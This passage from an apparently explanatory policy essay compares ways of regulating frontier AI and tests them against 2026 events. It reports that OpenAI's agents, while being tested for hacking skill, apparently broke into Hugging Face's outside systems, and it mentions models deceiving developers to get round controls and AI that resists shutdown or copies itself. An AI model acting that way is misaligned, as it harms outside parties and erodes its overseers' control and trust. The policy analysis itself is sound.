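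### The advocates' reply

People who want to ban superintelligence can accept all this and still find the existing rules inadequate, first because companies set their own thresholds and can relax them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

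Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because the world may be no safer if one careful company stops while the others continue. But that is also the best argument for a law, which would bind the competitors too. California's law does this only in part, because a company must follow its framework while it is in force but can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. European law is stricter, because the duty to reduce systemic risk stays the same whatever a company's policy is.

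The advocates also argue that compute thresholds don't keep up. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027, 15 months after the law passed. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, performance that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Newsom signed the law will by then take about a quarter as many:

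$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^{1.25}}\approx 2.5\times10^{25}$$

The department can only make recommendations, so legislators would still have to pass an amendment. Legislators have also asked the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the frontier, which would tend to raise the threshold. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objects to a federal proposal to block some state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies equally to a threshold that nobody updates.

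Their most basic objection is that none of these rules forbids building superintelligence. An EU regulator could take a dangerous model off the market, but the danger MIRI describes could begin inside a laboratory before there is a product to withdraw. Fines after an incident don't help if the incident is irreversible. Supporters of the existing rules can reply that reports and audits give governments the evidence and staff they would need for a ban. That is probably true, and it makes the state laws a reasonable first step even for someone who thinks they are far too weak, though they won't help if the dangerous system is built before governments go further.

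### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A middle course is to ban certain AI behaviors and uses. In September 2025, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

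The call itself doesn't list specific prohibitions, but the campaign gives examples. Some would ban uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, putting AI in charge of launching nuclear weapons, and passing it off as a human. Others would bar developers from building AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, or AI that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it. Another would prohibit the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

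This approach has advantages over a ban on superintelligence. Governments could agree on one rule without agreeing on the rest, and they already accept some of the rules in principle. For instance, the United States and China have both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a rule that diplomats can understand without a theory of intelligence.

The red lines about AI's own abilities are harder to apply. A court cannot punish a model for copying itself, so the law would have to require its developer to prevent this, and somebody would have to test whether the model could copy itself. "Significantly improving" raises the same problem of degree as "superintelligence". The reference to human authorisation also leaves a large gap, because a project in which AI designed its own successors would not cross that line if a company's managers approved every stage, even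 if it ended in superintelligence. A government that wanted to stop such projects would need a separate red line against automated AI research.

### What each approach would have caught in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and the arrival of a model with Astra's hacking skills make a useful test.

| Approach | Break-in at Hugging Face | Astra's hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | covered if the models were already on the European market | testing and risk reduction, but no prior approval |
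| State laws | probably no duty to report | published summary of the risk assessment |
| Company thresholds | did not prevent it | restricted access |
| Red lines | possibly a violation | a violation only if the release was uncontrolled |
| Ban on AGI or superintelligence | not covered | covered only if a court decided that Astra was AGI |

California's law was in force in July, and an unsupervised cyberattack is the sort of conduct that its definition of catastrophic risk describes. But developers only have to report "critical safety incidents", and most of these require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking, not their honesty, so the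 exception might apply if they deceived OpenAI, but it would not if they only got past a weak barrier. Legislators could close this gap by adding unauthorised entry into outside systems to the list of reportable incidents.

OpenAI's threshold worked for Astra because OpenAI measured the ability and then restricted access to it. The threshold was less useful in July because the agents caused harm during the measurement. A capability threshold therefore also needs a rule about safe testing.

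A ban on superintelligence would not have applied to either event unless it also covered precursors, as the British bill does. MIRI's compute limits would have prevented both events by stopping developers from training the models, but those limits would also have prevented nearly every other new model from the leading companies.

Even a well-drafted reporting rule depends on the developer noticing what has happened. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. New York's reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the law had been in force and had covered the attack, OpenAI could have waited until 23 July to report it, ten days after the attack ended.
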